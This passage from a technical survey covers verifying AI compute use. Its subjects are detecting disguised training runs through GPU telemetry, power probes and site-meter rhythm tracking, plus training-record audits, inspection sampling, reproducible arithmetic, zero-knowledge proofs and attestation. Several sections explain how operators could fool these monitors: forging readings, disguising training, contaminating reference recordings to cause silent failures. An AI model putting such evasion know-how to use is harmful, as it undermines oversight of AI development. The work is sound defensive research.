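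The extra detail does, however, make it possible to check whether a running model is as large, or as small, as its operator claims, because the number of operations in each matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions. The code published as sept-usc's *Wave* performs this check. Its tests use claims a quarter above or below the true size, and for the minimum-size check they profile the generation of only two tokens. Such a spot check can be practical even with a tool that greatly slows the work it profiles. Profiling one-thousandth of a job at the highest reported overhead would lengthen the whole job by about 5%.

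Recording less detail also reduces the slowdown. *WarpGuard* (2026), a system that traces the path a program takes through its code, ran one benchmark 9.3 times slower with its finest tracing but only 1.3 times slower when it recorded whole functions. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes building the counting and checking into the chip, beside the circuits that do the work, and estimates a minimal loss of speed, but this would require new chips. The nine slow readings already identify the class of an undisguised workload well enough that finer counters could add little. It is not known whether finer counters would expose the disguises that the nine readings miss.

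### When the operator can forge the readings

All the detection rates above assume that the readings are true. This assumption is reasonable in a cloud, where the provider collects the telemetry, but not when the operator owns the machine and can forge the readings.

Rahman and Tajdari break the condition into three guarantees. The monitor must read the counters by a path that the operator cannot alter, the chip must sign the readings so that nobody can substitute others or replay old ones, and the monitoring software must be protected from replacement. All three require tamper-resistant hardware, which current GPUs lack. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even on an H100, a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates existing counters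 as the weakest basis for metering computation against a hostile operator, because engineers designed them for debugging. Between states, then, a verifier would need hardware that does not yet exist to achieve the 98.2%, unless it took its readings with probes outside the chip.

### Puzzles for a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues studied what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the host nor the chip. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle over the network, checks the answer, and times the reply, rather than relying on the chip's own measure of how busy it is. A GPU busy with other work should reply late. Each puzzle includes fresh random numbers so that the operator can't prepare answers in advance.

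They built four kinds of puzzle, each of which loads a different part of the chip:

1. **Search.** The chip tries inputs to a scrambling function until one gives a sufficiently small output. Luck affects the time a great deal, so the verifier has to average many replies.
2. **Sequential calculation.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain. The times are much steadier.
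3. **Matrix multiplication.** This occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
4. **Memory.** The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments it asks for a calculation that needs those data. If the operator has moved them out to make room for something else, the reply takes longer.

The team ran the puzzles on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the older T4 and the H100, while language models were answering prompts on the same GPU. This slowed replies to the puzzles, and larger models generally slowed them more. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data on an H100, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was on the GPU. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit on the GPU alongside the test data, and pushing some of the data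 out caused a visible delay.

The first three puzzles compete with the permitted work for as long as they run, which raises power use and slows the language model. The memory test takes little power or time, but it reserves most of the chip's memory. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, 60 gigabytes of test data leave 20 for everything else. The test therefore seems better suited to confirming that a chip is idle, for example under an agreement to switch chips off, than to monitoring one that is supposed to serve a large model. The method also cannot distinguish one H100 from another. A quick answer shows that some H100 had free capacity, but the verifier still has to establish which one.

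Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indicators of activity, not proof. They set no thresholds and report no detection or false-alarm rates, which they leave for later work. All the competing AI jobs were inference, so the experiments don't show whether the delays differ between training a model and running it.

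## Experiments that measure power from outside the chip

An operator can forge a chip's reports of its power draw, but not the current in its supply cable. If the verifier owns a meter on that cable, the operator can change the readings only by changing what the hardware does. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this an important advantage, because disguising a job then means running it differently, usually more slowly. The meter supplies only one signal, whereas the telemetry classifier used nine kinds of reading, but the meter can sample that signal millions of times a second.

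Attaching a probe to a GPU requires physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The probe and its recorder also need protection from tampering, since an operator who could no longer forge the chip's readings might try to forge the probe's. The verifier also needs a legal right to install the equipment, which would require regulation at home or a treaty abroad.

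Three studies from autumn 2026 tested how much such a meter can reveal. Two measured a single GPU, and the third simulated a meter on the supply of a whole data centre.

### A coil around one GPU's power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around an H200's power cables. They took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The coil does not respond to steady current, so the recordings show how the current varies but not how much energy the chip uses in total. An instrument like this could help identify the class of a workload but could not count its operations.

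They made 930 recordings. 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training, account for 680 of them. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI cases, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. A two-stage random forest, similar to the one used on telemetry, classified each recording from 30 features, most of which describe how much of the variation falls into each frequency band. The forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate.

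Training is recognizable mainly by the dip in current during each optimizer update, since the current stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes. An idle chip also draws little current, but the fluctuations in its current are mostly high-frequency noise, while those during an update are mostly low-frequency.

A verifier may not need such a fast instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned their data in steps to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy stayed between 92% and 97%. At two bytes a reading, sampling at that rate instead of the full rate would cut the data from a large cluster of 100,000 GPUs from two terabytes a second to about eight gigabytes.

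### How well the coil detects disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. That range reflects how much the result varied among the 17 models.

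The forest uses features computed over a whole recording, so a single short dip barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for one deep, low-frequency dip anywhere in the five seconds. This raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule after they knew which disguise had evaded the forest, so the 98% is weak evidence about how well the method would detect a new disguise. The rule also caused some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

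Every disguise slowed training, with measured reductions in speed of 28% to 69%. A job that normally takes a month would take from about six weeks to more than three months.

These results are better than the 43% detection rate that Rahman and Tajdari reported for a similar disguise against telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the improvement to the higher sampling rate. That may be right, but Rahman and Tajdari's attacker also had a copy of the classifier to work against, while Gargiulo and Kulp's did not.

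Kimpson later tested how well this approach transfers to other recordings. He rebuilt two of the forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to his own measurements of another H200 job, taken with the same kind of probe. One forest was built without examples of disguised training. It wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the time the chip spent reading prompts, but it completely missed one of his three concealed training jobs. The other forest was built with such examples and caught all three, but it also flagged every window of prompt reading, which is a normal part of serving customers.

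The comparison is rough, because Kimpson's model was much smaller and his rebuilt forests reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which of the two errors to expect.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

A classifier of this kind depends on the verifier anticipating the right disguises. Kimpson avoided this by using only examples of permitted work. In his signature check, the operator declares every job the chip will run, and the verifier records the chip while it runs them. The verifier then fits a model to these recordings and flags anything that departs from them. Evasion becomes harder because hidden training has to resemble the particular jobs on the list, not just look unlike ordinary training.

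The model is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference data at random values of randomly chosen features. A typical recording has many near neighbours, so separating it from the rest takes many splits, while an unusual one takes few. The fewer splits a new recording needs, the higher its score. The verifier sets the alarm threshold so that only 5% of a second recording of declared work scores above it.

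Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The monitor scored the latest five seconds of current once a second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were too high.

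The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began.

Some of these percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The test day included only one kind of disguise, and the results for the other disguises come from data that Kimpson had also used to develop the method. Nobody tuned the disguises against this monitor. Kimpson also left out the disguise that had caused the most trouble for both earlier classifiers.

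The figure of one false alarm in 8.8 hours also needs caution. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. Text generation accounted for only 28 minutes and prompt reading for none. The absence of alarms in those 28 minutes is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is still practically unknown. The score ranges also overlapped. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

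An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and its scores did not distinguish that work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The monitor could suit an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but it would be a poor fit for a commercial cloud, where tenants start new programs all day.

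### Loud and silent failures

The reference can be incomplete even if everyone is honest. For example, the operator might declare text generation and idling, but the inspectors might record only text generation. When Kimpson tested this mistake, the monitor still detected hidden training, but it also signalled an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. He calls this a loud failure because the verifier can tell from the repeated alarms on permitted work that something is wrong.

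A silent failure is worse, because the monitor misses training and raises no false alarms that would reveal the problem. Kimpson produced one by leaving idling out of the first recording, which the model learns from, but including it in the second, which sets the threshold. Idling scored high because it was missing from the first recording, which raised the threshold. Training then scored below the threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

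An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. In Kimpson's tests, training that made up about a twentieth of the second recording was enough. The verifier therefore needs another way to rule out training during the recording, because it is still building the monitor. Similarly, nuclear inspectors who compare warheads with a template must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

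Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with work known to be training. One such test would have exposed the broken monitor in his idling example, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training when a working monitor flagged all of it. But when he put training into the second recording, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing one disguised job entirely. The test work must therefore resemble the declared work as closely as a cheater's would.

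The reference also goes out of date. One recorded from a few minutes of one day's text generation flagged 29% of the text generation from other days, so Kimpson advises verifiers to record it over several sessions. A reference for an operator with many models and changing traffic would have to be far larger, and his experiment does not show how much more work it would take to record.

### The rhythm of a whole site

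A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 of these probes. A single meter on the site's electricity supply would be far easier to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues asked whether it would be enough.

Their method relies on a large training job keeping its chips in step. The site's power draw is high while the chips compute and falls by roughly 30% while they exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle. Requests arrive at different times, and the serving software regroups them at every step, so the fluctuations in power spread over many frequencies.

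This rhythm is a known problem for electrical engineers. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary data centres draw fairly smooth power because their many independent jobs average out. A training site can draw hundreds of megawatts in a pattern that repeats for as long as the job runs. The swings may amplify natural oscillations of the grid, and faster ones could strain the shafts of nearby generators. This is good evidence that large training jobs produce a visible rhythm, but it doesn't show that a meter could reliably distinguish them from everything else a site might run.

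Utilities already have suitable instruments in many places. Phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current at key points on the grid, work well for swings that occur about 0.1 to 2 times per second, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. The swings caused by training fall within this range. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which is responsible for grid reliability, also called for better monitoring of large computing sites. But its alert is addressed to grid companies, and the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that it carries no penalties for those that fail to act. An AI regulator would presumably still need its own right to the data.

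### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training job varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole cluster for seconds or hours, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency then misses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

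The tracker divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It expresses each strength as a contrast, the natural logarithm of its ratio to the median strength in that piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces, with one frequency for each, that has the highest score:

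V = (C − M) / N

- C is the sum of the contrasts along the path.
- M is the total number of frequency steps that the path moves up or down.
- N is the number of pieces.

In a recording with only three pieces, a training rhythm that has a contrast of 2 in each piece and drifts by one frequency step scores (6 − 1) / 3, or about 1.7. Random peaks of the same height that lie five steps apart score (6 − 10) / 3, or about −1.3, because the path is penalized for jumping between them. A full recording has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The tracker reports training if the best path scores above roughly 0.91, a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training job exceeded.

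Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a working site, so they simulated them. Each simulated site ran one dominant job alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. When the dominant job was undisguised training, the tracker detected it in every recording when its rhythm drifted moderately, and in 96% of recordings at the most extreme drift they tried. A fixed-frequency test detected it in 98% of recordings when the rhythm was steady but only 23% at moderate drift.

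The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, the detection rate dropped to 32%, because each reading then covers about one whole cycle and the high and low phases cancel out. An ordinary meter that reports energy use every few minutes would not detect the cycle.

### Hiding for a day

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all. In 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of the recordings. The most effective disguise they found, a variant they added afterwards, hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

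A frontier training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can accumulate evidence. For each five-minute window, the researchers computed p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training job that scored at least as high. They converted p to a factor, 1/(2√p), and multiplied the factors together over the day. A window in the top 1% contributes a factor of at least 5, while one in the middle of the range contributes about 0.7, which lowers the product. The verifier raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. For a site without a large training job, the factors average about one, so the product has at most about a one-in-1,000 chance of ever getting that high. A run whose windows all outscored the 5,000 simulated ones would trigger the alarm within ten minutes.

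With this rule, the verifier caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test would probably never have flagged 25 of the 200 runs, because the evidence in those runs did not grow on average. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent. A permitted job with a steady cycle would violate that assumption for as long as it ran, and the same problem limits repeated telemetry readings.

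Disguises that worked at all also made training less efficient. The best-hidden runs needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality of model, or 81% more after some tuning. Another version needed 267% more, and the verifier still flagged every run within six hours. With 93% more computation, the run that would take 10,000 A100s just under seven weeks would take them more than 13. But these figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on one A100, and nobody knows whether they would be similar for a frontier model. A disguise that needs less extra computation may also exist outside the eight kinds that the researchers tried.

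### Other loads with the same rhythm

A detection shows that the site's power has a steady, training-like cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that had such a cycle without training a model, and their detectors flagged every one at least 97% of the time. One was a repetitive scientific-style calculation, another was inference with requests arriving in regular pulses, and a third was the hardware's own power control. They measured a power-control cycle on a real A100 at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, which is inside the range that the tracker searches. They suspect that bulk inference, such as running a model over a large set of test questions, could also look like training.

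Better detectors would remove some of these errors, but no test based on a power recording can distinguish two jobs that produce the same recording. For example, a chip that goes through every stage of training and then discards the new weights draws the same power as one that keeps them. This case matters little, since a cheater has no reason to imitate training. Legitimate loads whose power use cycles like that of training matter much more, because they could lead a regulator to accuse an operator who has complied with the rules. A verifier could list the known cycles of each site's equipment, as gravitational-wave observatories do with their instruments, but it would need access to the site to do so.

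The tracker also doesn't reveal how large a training job is. This is a problem if the rules permit fine-tuning or training below a compute threshold, because permitted jobs also have rhythms in their power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* showed that total energy only weakly limits how much work a cheating operator can hide. Estimates are more useful when the operator cooperates and the job is known to be ordinary language-model training. *FLOP Around and Find Out LLM Training Workload Size*, a forum post, reports a median error of 12.9% from power alone on two older GPUs. On workloads designed to fool a refined version of the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The power readings came from the GPUs' own sensors, and nobody has yet shown that an outside meter would do as well.

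Equipment between the chips and the meter, such as batteries large enough to absorb the swings in power, can also remove the rhythm from the meter's readings. Operators may install such batteries simply to protect the grid. The verifier could place a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, since they would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries were inside the server racks, either option would require much of the same work as installing probes close to the hardware.

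### From one GPU and a simulation to a working cluster

The evidence comes from two very different scales, with nothing measured in between.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of sensor | Power cables of one GPU | Power cables of one GPU | Electricity supply of a site |
| Data | Measured | Measured | Simulated |
| Scale | One H200, 17 models of 4–21 billion parameters, five-second recordings | One H200, one model of 168 million parameters, 23.4 hours | One dominant job and eight small ones, recordings of five minutes to a day |
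| Result without disguise | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 96% detected at 1% false alarms |
| Result with disguise | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | All 188 hidden episodes caught, median delay 3.0 seconds | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Main limits | Few disguises; no text generation among the inference jobs | Little busy declared work; needs a trustworthy reference | Unverified model of inference; detects any similar rhythm |

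The measurements on single GPUs cannot confirm the simulation. A lone GPU has no other chips to exchange gradients with, so it lacks the pause that produces the rhythm in a whole site's power draw. On one busy A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. They based their simulated training on published measurements of data-centre power, but they devised the simulated inference themselves, and nobody has compared it with recordings from a real service. The false-alarm rate depends directly on the simulated inference, because the verifier sets its threshold according to the power that inference draws.

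There is still no test on a large working cluster with a meter on the power supply and a trustworthy record of what the chips were doing. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several GPUs with an external meter, but in October 2026 they did not have the hardware, and Kimpson's study that followed in late November again used a single GPU. Companies usually keep site-level measurements to themselves. Even for individual GPUs, the power data behind earlier research on energy saving is mostly isolated or unpublished, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which presents a new set of recordings from fine-tuning and inference.

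Such a test would have to include long stretches of ordinary customer traffic as well as training. If a monitor runs for a month without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about three a month, at 95% confidence. To show that a site would produce less than one false alarm a month, researchers would need about three months of inference without an alarm. A cloud provider or AI developer could collect those recordings on its own clusters, where it already knows which jobs are training.

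## Ways to check what an operator says it ran

A verifier with only a power meter has to guess which job produced the readings. The operator can remove the guesswork by declaring every job and supplying evidence that the declaration is true. Kimpson's signature check provides some of that evidence by comparing the current a chip draws with recordings of declared work. Other methods check the computation itself, including its input data and the weights it produced, so a verifier can learn about content that no meter can measure.

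An operator can truthfully declare one training run and carry out another on machines it never mentioned, and the first run will pass every check. Shavit concedes that companies could disclose records of their large runs without proving that they had trained nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record all of a data centre's traffic, does not cover undeclared computers. These checks therefore also need a way to account for the chips, such as a registry.

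The designs mostly assume an operator that will cheat only if it can still appear honest, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. This assumption favours the verifier, because such an operator has to get past every check.

### Snapshots, training records and inspections

Shavit's 2023 scheme combines evidence from the chip, the developer and the supply chain:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy and keeps it on the chip. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes.
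2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the data in the order of use, the settings, and regular saved copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. At first it gives the inspectors only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.
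4. For each hash that the inspectors find, the developer must produce a training record that leads to those weights. On a small, disconnected cluster that both sides trust, they re-run short stretches of the training and compare the results with the checkpoints. Programs on the same cluster can then test whether the data or the finished model broke a rule.
5. Governments track chips from the factory to their owners, so that the inspectors have a complete list to sample from.

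The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. They work as evidence because each contains millions or billions of numbers, and it should be very hard to find another training history that produces exactly the same ones.

An operator could still try to invent a training history. It might pass off a snapshot of trained weights as the random weights a model starts from. It might also report one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit would block both tricks by making developers generate the starting weights with a public random-number generator, so that inspectors can reproduce them. He also suggests that developers commit to their data and settings by hashing them before training starts, when nobody can know what the snapshots will contain. It isn't clear how to do this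 for reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance.

Shavit presents this scheme as a design with open problems. He left to later research the problem of finding an efficient test that would catch every forged training record. Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to detect whether a chip was training a model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 might reduce the number of exempt chips, but with some false alarms. Many chips already sold also lack the security features the scheme needs.

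### How many checks are enough

Nobody can re-run everything, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, so all n miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the number of checks needed does not depend on how many records there are, so 300 checks are enough for ten thousand records or ten billion.

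Rarer cheating takes more checks to find. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. But an operator that keeps cheating is more likely to be caught. If it falsifies 0.1% of its records for a year and the verifier makes 300 checks a month, the year's 3,600 checks have a 97% chance of catching it.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If checks recognised only half of the false records they examined, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting cheating when 1% of records are false, rather than 95%. The formula also applies only to work that appears in the records.

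Shavit uses a version of the same calculation to work out how many chips to inspect. If an operator has 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations over 30 days would need about 3,800 of them at full speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 will hold at least one from the run, so about 3.6% of all the operator's chips will hold evidence. Inspecting about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year, then gives a 90% chance of catching the run. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from the first half could come from a run that stopped before reaching the limit.

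He estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock of chips, and smaller runs need many more inspections.

### The same code gives different numbers

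Re-running an operator's code is not a simple test, because identical code can give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between chips. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

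A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences can grow during training because each step starts from the results of the last. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that, with the same code, data and random seed, repeated training runs produced identical models on one type of GPU but a different model on another type. A verifier using a different type of GPU from the operator's therefore can't simply compare hashes of the weights, because any difference in the weights changes the hash.

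The verifier could accept results that are close but not identical. Proof-of-Learning (2021), an early method of this kind, re-ran the training between selected checkpoints and allowed a small distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones. Other researchers soon forged records that passed. Since then, researchers have worked on adding tests that are harder to fool and on making the re-run match the original numbers exactly.

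### Tests on small models

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) takes the first direction with a method called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer hashes its whole dataset, and the hash determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changed even one document in the record, the data order would be completely different and would no longer match the checkpoints.

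The verifier can test that fit because a language model predicts a text better than comparable unseen text just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. Each checkpoint should therefore do best on the data that the developer says came immediately before it. Testing this takes only forward passes on a sample of the data. With a 1% sample, the researchers estimate that the test uses 1.3% of the compute of the original training, little enough to test every checkpoint and re-run only the suspicious ones.

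The researchers tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and confirmed the memory effect on models of up to one billion. The tests exposed records that joined two runs, fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging others, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out.

Secret extra data were harder to find, because the verifier cannot test a model's memory of text that the verifier doesn't know about. Extra training moves the weights further than usual, and the researchers could detect this when they added 50% more text of the same kind to a stretch of training, or 5% more in the form of computer code. Modest additions to a few stretches would escape detection. This is a serious weakness if the rule concerns dangerous material, because a violator may need only a small amount. The method also does not work for reinforcement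 learning, and it reveals the data and the weights to the verifier unless the two sides use a secure cluster.

Srivastava and colleagues took the second direction. Their trainer computes in a more precise number format than the model needs and rounds after each layer. Two chips usually round to the same number, but occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded when a result is close to a boundary, and an auditor using a different chip rounds the same way.

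With this log, training gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million. The prototype lengthened training by 20–40% for the trainer and 30–70% for the auditor. The auditor repeats the entire run. If the two disagree, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first diverged, so a judge has to repeat only that part. A government that audited every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them together, a point Choi and colleagues make about full re-running in general.

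*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes results match across chips by forcing every chip to add numbers in the same order. On an A100, this slowed both training and inference of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%. Verde is meant for a customer who gives the same job to several computing providers. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step, then to one operation within it, and recomputes only that operation. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

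The customer is sure to get the right result if at least one provider is honest. This guarantee may suit Gensyn, a company where several of the researchers work, which wants to pool GPUs whose owners nobody trusts. The method is a poor fit for a treaty, because the verifier would have to trust the second provider, which would need the operator's data and weights.

By 2026, exact re-running had extended to somewhat larger models. Cankaya reports reproducing the inference of a four-billion-parameter model bit for bit. His software imitates the order in which the original chip added its numbers, so the operator does not have to slow its own work. The operator only has to log details such as the chip type, software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. The software is an unoptimized proof of concept.

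*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable reduced its speed by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. Frontier runs use thousands of chips and often have to split individual layers among several of them. When layers are split this way, the paper reports, running the existing software in its repeatable mode reduces the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose a new program to avoid this loss but have not built it.

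### Proof without disclosure

All these methods need somebody to handle the operator's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it convinces the verifier that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the private data behind it. An operator could publish a hash of its model and later prove that the model with that hash produced a particular answer to a given question. The verifier would learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

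To make such a proof, software rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. The operator commits to the values in these equations, and the proof shows that they satisfy random tests which false values would almost certainly fail. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is slow. Cankaya, Srivastava and colleagues, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collect these costs from earlier experiments:

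| What the proof covered | Time to produce it |
|---|---|
| One forward pass of a model with 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| One forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| One fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model, changing only small added matrices | About 250 seconds on an A100 |
| One training step of a 10-million-parameter image model on 16 images | 22 minutes |

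Arun and colleagues put the last of these at about 15 minutes, citing the same experiment. The 2ND rule implies that the forward pass in the second row takes about a third of a second on an A100 at half its peak speed, so proving it took roughly 2,400 times as long as running it. The existing systems also prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from what the GPU did.

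Proving only a sample of requests keeps the overhead manageable for inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If no proof failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's recorded requests had broken the rules. Extrapolating from much smaller models, he expects that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance.

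Training is much harder to prove. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving it would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that a different design, which nobody has built, could reduce the developer's cost to a single-digit percentage at frontier scale. They say a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months.

In their blueprint, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure before the run begins. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and devices on the network hash the traffic between machines. An auditor can then pick any step and choose random numbers within it to check. The developer repeats the step on ordinary GPUs and produces a zero-knowledge proof for those numbers alone. If the auditor checks 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers in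 the step is about 10⁻²⁰, by the same formula as before. Most of the saving comes from proving only this sample. The design could also keep a running count of operations inside the proofs, so that a developer could not exceed a promised limit within the declared run without failing the check.

The estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model is 2% to 10% of the training budget. Most of that comes from repeatable arithmetic, assuming the rate measured on the seven-billion-parameter model. The estimate leaves out the overhead of splitting layers among chips. The blueprint covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet extend to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

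The researchers list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They presumably mean a proof of the GPU's exact arithmetic, since they also cite the fine-tuning step in the table. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol, so the 36 months are better read as a research target than as a delivery date.

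### Attestation and purpose-built chips

Attestation is a way for hardware to identify the software it is running. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key it holds. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can then compare the signed hash with a list of approved programs. The hash identifies the program but reveals little about how its owner uses it, so the approved software would also have to log the data and settings.

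Some of this technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 can run jobs in a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, though somewhat more slowly. Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to equip their chips with Caliptra, an open design for the component that protects the keys and checks the firmware. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that trains a model on a developer's behalf and signs a record of the data, settings and result. The prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

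These products protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider or a thief, but a verifier has to worry about the chip's own owner. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Physical attacks have weakened trust in secure chips in general, because an owner can work on a chip undisturbed indefinitely.

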